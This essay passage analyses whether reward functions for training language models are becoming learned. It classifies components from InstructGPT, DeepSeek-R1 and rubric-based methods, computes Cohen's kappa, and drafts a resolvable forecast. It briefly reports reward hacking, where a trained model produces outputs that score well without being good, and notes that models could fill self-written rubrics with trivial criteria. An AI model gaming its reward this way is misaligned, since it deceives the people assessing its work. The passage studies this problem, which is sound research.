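Some weaker versions of the forecast are already true. Under the form and fitting tests, developers have used learned components since at least InstructGPT. Eureka's reward code makes the same claim true under the author test. A version that allows no human choice anywhere upstream can never be true, because tracing design back through labels and fitness measures always leads to a human choice. A version with no date can't turn out false, because it could always come true later.

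The four versions of the forecast in the table could each still prove true or false. The author version seems the most likely to prove true, since models now write rubrics and tests cheaply. The compute version would be the hardest to check, because a developer who upgrades a judge may well change its prompt and the rubric at the same time.

None of the four would settle the argument with Byrnes. He was writing about brain-like AGI, which isn't in the population. He also doubts that a language model could write the reward code he wants, so even if the author version came true for chatbots, he could reasonably say it was irrelevant to his claim.

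### Scoring documented training runs

InstructGPT's 2022 reward combined a network fitted to contractors' rankings with a hand-written penalty for drifting from the starting model.

DeepSeek then moved in two directions within about a month. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes one of them, which was to have the company's own model judge answers to open-ended questions by voting over several judgments of each case. On RewardBench, a benchmark for judges, voting over six attempts raised the model's average from 87.0 to 89.6. This is modest evidence that such a component passes the compute test, since nobody had to write a new criterion to get the gain.

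In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which it had trained to reason without neural reward models. DeepSeek had found that these models may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale training, where the model being trained learns to produce outputs that score well without being good. Retraining the reward model would also have required more computation and complicated the process. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward methods, describes the two kinds of rules used to train R1. Accuracy rewards checked mathematical answers and ran code against unit tests, and format rewards checked the structure of the output.

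Researchers have since turned to rubrics for answers that no program can check. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the basic formula:

r(x, y) = w₁s(c₁, x, y) + w₂s(c₂, x, y) + … + w_K s(c_K, x, y)

where x is the prompt, y the answer, c a criterion, s the score for that criterion and w its weight. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to research questions and write long answers, every question has its own criteria, and a judge model scores each one 0, 0.5 or 1.

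Several runs from 2026 combine such a rubric, or at least a judge, with rules:

- *V-Rubrics* (2026) trains models to answer questions about images. It blends a judged rubric with a reward for the right final answer and adds a format check. If the judge confirms one of the listed pitfalls, the response loses its credit for both the rubric and the final answer.
- *SearchArt* (2026) trains a search agent and applies rules first, such as an exact match with the reference answer. A language model decides only if the rules can't, for example because the agent used another name for the same person.
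- *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) has the model write its own rubric before answering. It rewards the answer for meeting that rubric and a reference one, and adds a format reward.

The table scores some of these components and the three hard cases. Where a component has both a text and a judge, the form column is based on what computes the score, and the author column on who wrote the criteria.

| Component | Form | Author | Fitting | Compute |
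|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's reward model (hard case: labelled comparisons) | learned | learned | learned | unclear, since new labels need people |
| InstructGPT's drift penalty | not learned | not learned | not learned | not learned |
| DeepSeek-R1's accuracy reward | not learned | not learned, if people wrote the answers and tests | not learned | not learned |
| DeepSeek-R1's format reward | not learned | not learned | not learned | not learned |
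| Hospital model's rubric score | learned | depends on who wrote the items | not learned, if the judge is general-purpose | learned |
| Hospital model's format and tag checks | not learned | not learned | not learned | not learned |
| Score for meeting the model's own rubric | learned | learned | learned | unclear |
| Human constitution, scored directly by a general-purpose judge (hard case) | learned | not learned | not learned | learned |
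| Tests that a model wrote in one attempt (hard case) | not learned | learned | not learned | not learned |

#### Does the trend differ by test?

The result depends on which test is used, although the table covers only a few runs. Under the form test, the main component went from learned in 2022 to not learned in R1's reasoning training, then back to learned in the hospital model. The newer rewards also do better than R1's on the compute test, because a judge improves with a larger model or more votes, while fixed rules don't. The fitting test shows no such recovery if the new judges are general-purpose models. This test is the closest to what "learned" ordinarily means in machine learning, and under it, replacing a reward model with a prompted judge is a step away from the forecast.

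Differences between tasks probably explain part of this. DeepSeek could use rules for mathematics because the answers can be checked, whereas contractors and judges were scoring open-ended answers. A fair test would follow one kind of task over time.

The author test shows the clearest movement, at least in research on rubrics. *RARE* (2026) describes criteria that people write or language models generate, and its method replaces a criterion during training once it no longer distinguishes between answers. *MatrixReward* (2026) discusses two other methods, which shift weight between criteria during training. One bases the weights on how much the model's current answers differ on each criterion, and the other favours dimensions where the model falls short or has stopped improving.

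People have kept more control over the formula itself. *EvoRS* (2026) points out that the procedures that turn criteria into a reward have generally stayed the same. In the weighted sum, models increasingly supply the c's and sometimes the w's, while a person decides how to combine them.

Designers who add a learned component tend to add a coded one too. Ouyang and colleagues added the drift penalty because training could overoptimise their reward model. *Think-with-Rubrics* added its format reward because a model that writes its own rubric could fill it with trivial criteria and then meet them all. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits a rubric writer to people's preferences and includes a format check in the writer's training. If each learned component needs a short hand-written safeguard, the share of learned components could stay near half no matter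 how well learning works.

One coded component in *CLR-voyance* suggests the opposite. This optional reward counts up to three phrases or list markers that look like reasoning steps. It encodes a person's idea of how to think, which Sutton warned against, and the standard reward leaves it out. Rewards may well stop including advice on how to do a task but keep format checks and penalties.

### Can two people apply the rule?

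A classification rule is usable only if people who apply it separately get the same answers. Suppose two raters read the same descriptions of 20 components, without talking to each other, and classify them like this:

| | Second rater: learned | Second rater: not learned |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: learned | 7 | 3 |
| First rater: not learned | 3 | 7 |

They agree on 14 of 20, or 70%, which sounds decent. But each of them called half the components learned, so two people tossing coins would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

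κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Here pₑ = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so κ = (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. The raters achieved 40% of the agreement that chance left available.

Kappa is most useful when one answer is rare. Suppose each rater labels only two of the 20 components as learned, with no overlap between their choices. They agree on the other 16 components, or 80%. By chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so kappa is about −0.11. Their percentage agreement is higher than before, but they disagree about every component that either of them called learned.

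Twenty components are too few to estimate kappa reliably. With 14 agreements out of 20, a rough 95% interval for kappa is about 0 to 0.8. With 140 out of 200, it would be about 0.27 to 0.53, though probably a little wider because components from the same developer tend to resemble each other.

If all six of the raters' disagreements concern AI judges, the rule probably needs one more sentence about judges. If they are scattered, the published descriptions may be too thin for anyone to classify. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two raters watched robots, and their scores correlated at 0.83 on whether the robot had done the task but only at 0.54 on whether it had done so in the way they expected. A rule should avoid the question "is this mostly human design?" because it is more like the second of these, whereas "did a network compute this score?" is more like the first.

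### A statement that could resolve

Here is a version based on the fitting test, because that is closest to what researchers ordinarily mean:

> This forecast covers the 20 most downloaded open-weight language models released on Hugging Face in 2029 whose technical reports list every reward component used in reinforcement learning, with at most one model per developer. In at least 11 of them, at least half of the components will be learned. A component is learned if a network that the developer trained for this reward computes its score, or if an automated process chose its text or code based on a measured score.

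One can try it on past models first. InstructGPT would count towards the 11, since one of its two components was learned. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning rewards would not, since neither of their two components was learned. The hospital model wouldn't count either if its judge is general-purpose.

InstructGPT passes only because the statement says "at least half", and it would fail if the statement said "more than half". It would pass even the stricter version if the researchers had put the drift penalty in the training loss instead of the reward, which some methods do with much the same effect. So the statement needs a rule for penalties as well as a threshold. A threshold can also make a question pointless. Parallel Forecast gives the example of asking when machines could do 100% of jobs, where the answer might depend on a few odd jobs that are hard to automate for uninteresting reasons. A threshold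 of "all components" would similarly make the forecast depend on format checks.

#### Trying the hard cases

A constitution applied by a general-purpose judge is easy to resolve as not learned. But if a developer fine-tuned the judge on fifty examples, it would count as learned, even if hardly any of its verdicts changed. Parallel Forecast calls this a spurious resolution, and gives the hypothetical example of the US government nationalising Ford for reasons to do with cars, which would technically nationalise an AI lab because Ford had a division working on self-driving. Requiring a minimum of, say, 1,000 training examples for a component to count as learned would be arbitrary but easy to check.

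Constitutional AI is a harder case because its fitted network makes it count as learned, even where that network only imitates a general-purpose judge. Excluding such networks would require a limit, such as half, on the share of labels that may come from the judge, because Bai and colleagues' network also learned from human comparisons for helpfulness.

A reward model trained on human comparisons is easy to classify. Its labelling instructions may have determined most of the labels, but that doesn't affect its classification under the statement, and it shouldn't if two raters are to agree.

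The phrase "chose by a measured score" is unclear for model-written tests, because a developer who throws out tests that a reference solution fails has, in a weak sense, selected by a score. It seems better not to count this as selection. A process that ranks correct tests by how many wrong programs they catch would count. If a rubric changes during training, as in *RARE*, the raters also need to know which version to score. The simplest choice is the version in use at the end.

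Another weakness is that reward components are hard to count. Gaebler and colleagues' reward is one weighted sum of 89 items, so it could count as one component or 89. The definition could include only the terms that a developer adds together at the top level of the reward. But the pitfall rule in *V-Rubrics* cancels credit instead of adding a term, so the definition would have to cover vetoes too. *SearchArt* has a rule and a judge inside one reward, and someone would have to decide whether to count them as one component or two.

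Finally, the result could depend on something irrelevant. Parallel Forecast points out that forecasters could answer a question about how efficiently the best Dota 2 agent would learn in 2020 just by working out whether OpenAI would build another one. Similarly, a popular training library that adds format and length checks by default could by itself make this forecast fail. The forecast should be void if fewer than 20 developers publish full lists.

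Nobody knows yet which side these repairs will help, so they differ from Delta's extra clauses, though they may look similar. The teacher in Lakatos's dialogue also repairs his argument more than once. He says openly that he is replacing the second version with a third, because he thinks it would be dishonest to make "surreptitious changes" that begin with "I meant". People who disagree about the forecast could be equally open by numbering its drafts, and could agree to stop revising it in, say, 2027.

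They could then attach probabilities. Tetlock and colleagues describe a tournament that used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives the statement a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it comes true and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. One result isn't enough to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one, and the tournament used more than 200 questions. But combining the four tests, the three meanings of "replace" and a few dates would already give several dozen statements, though their results would be related.

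### Does a research heuristic need a resolution rule?

A defender of the forecast could reply that Sutton was telling researchers what to work on, and that advice doesn't need a closing date. Someone who said in 1970 that computers would progress faster than rockets was right in an obvious sense, but it is surprisingly hard to write a criterion that captures why. A precise question can also miss what made a claim interesting. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, 2021) notes that the way you ask can be a large factor in how much you learn from the forecasts. Counting components in technical reports may measure how developers write reports more than it tests what Sutton had in mind.

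Much of this seems right for Sutton, whose essay made no prediction about rewards. It is less convincing for Mathewson, because following his advice could make results worse if it is wrong. *RUBAS* would have produced slightly less safe agents if it had used weights from a model. Anyone who says that learned rewards have already taken over is making a factual claim, which needs a rule for testing it, as any factual claim does.

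A heuristic can also be tested without setting a date, by counting how often learned components beat hand-written ones on the same task. Researchers regularly make such comparisons. DERL's formulas beat the strongest method with hand-designed step rewards on the hardest household tasks, while LEARN-Opt's average run did worse than the hand-written reward on all five of its tasks. The count would probably make the forecast look better than it is, because people who invent a learning method choose what to compare it with and are more eager to publish a win. If the learned option still lost most of these comparisons, it would be hard to keep recommending it as a rule of thumb.

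### What closed developers don't publish

The sample statement covers only open-weight models because the developers of closed ones rarely publish a full list of reward components. Anthropic publishes Claude's constitution and OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, but readers can't tell from either text alone how the developer turned it into a reward.

This leaves out many of the most capable systems. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a leading open-weight model, acknowledged that the model had less knowledge of the world than closed models such as Gemini 3.0 Pro and did worse on complex tasks. If the forecast is about what happens as AI advances, closed models would be the first ones to examine.

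It isn't clear which way their absence biases the result. A large company can afford more human labels and reward-model training, but also more engineers to write rules. Even a published list can leave a component's classification unclear. For example, a rater who knows that DeepSeek-R1's reward ran unit tests may still not know who wrote them. An outside auditor with access to a closed developer's training code could apply an agreed rule and publish only the totals under each test. Those totals would reveal very little about how the company trains its models, but they would be enough to resolve a statement like the one above.
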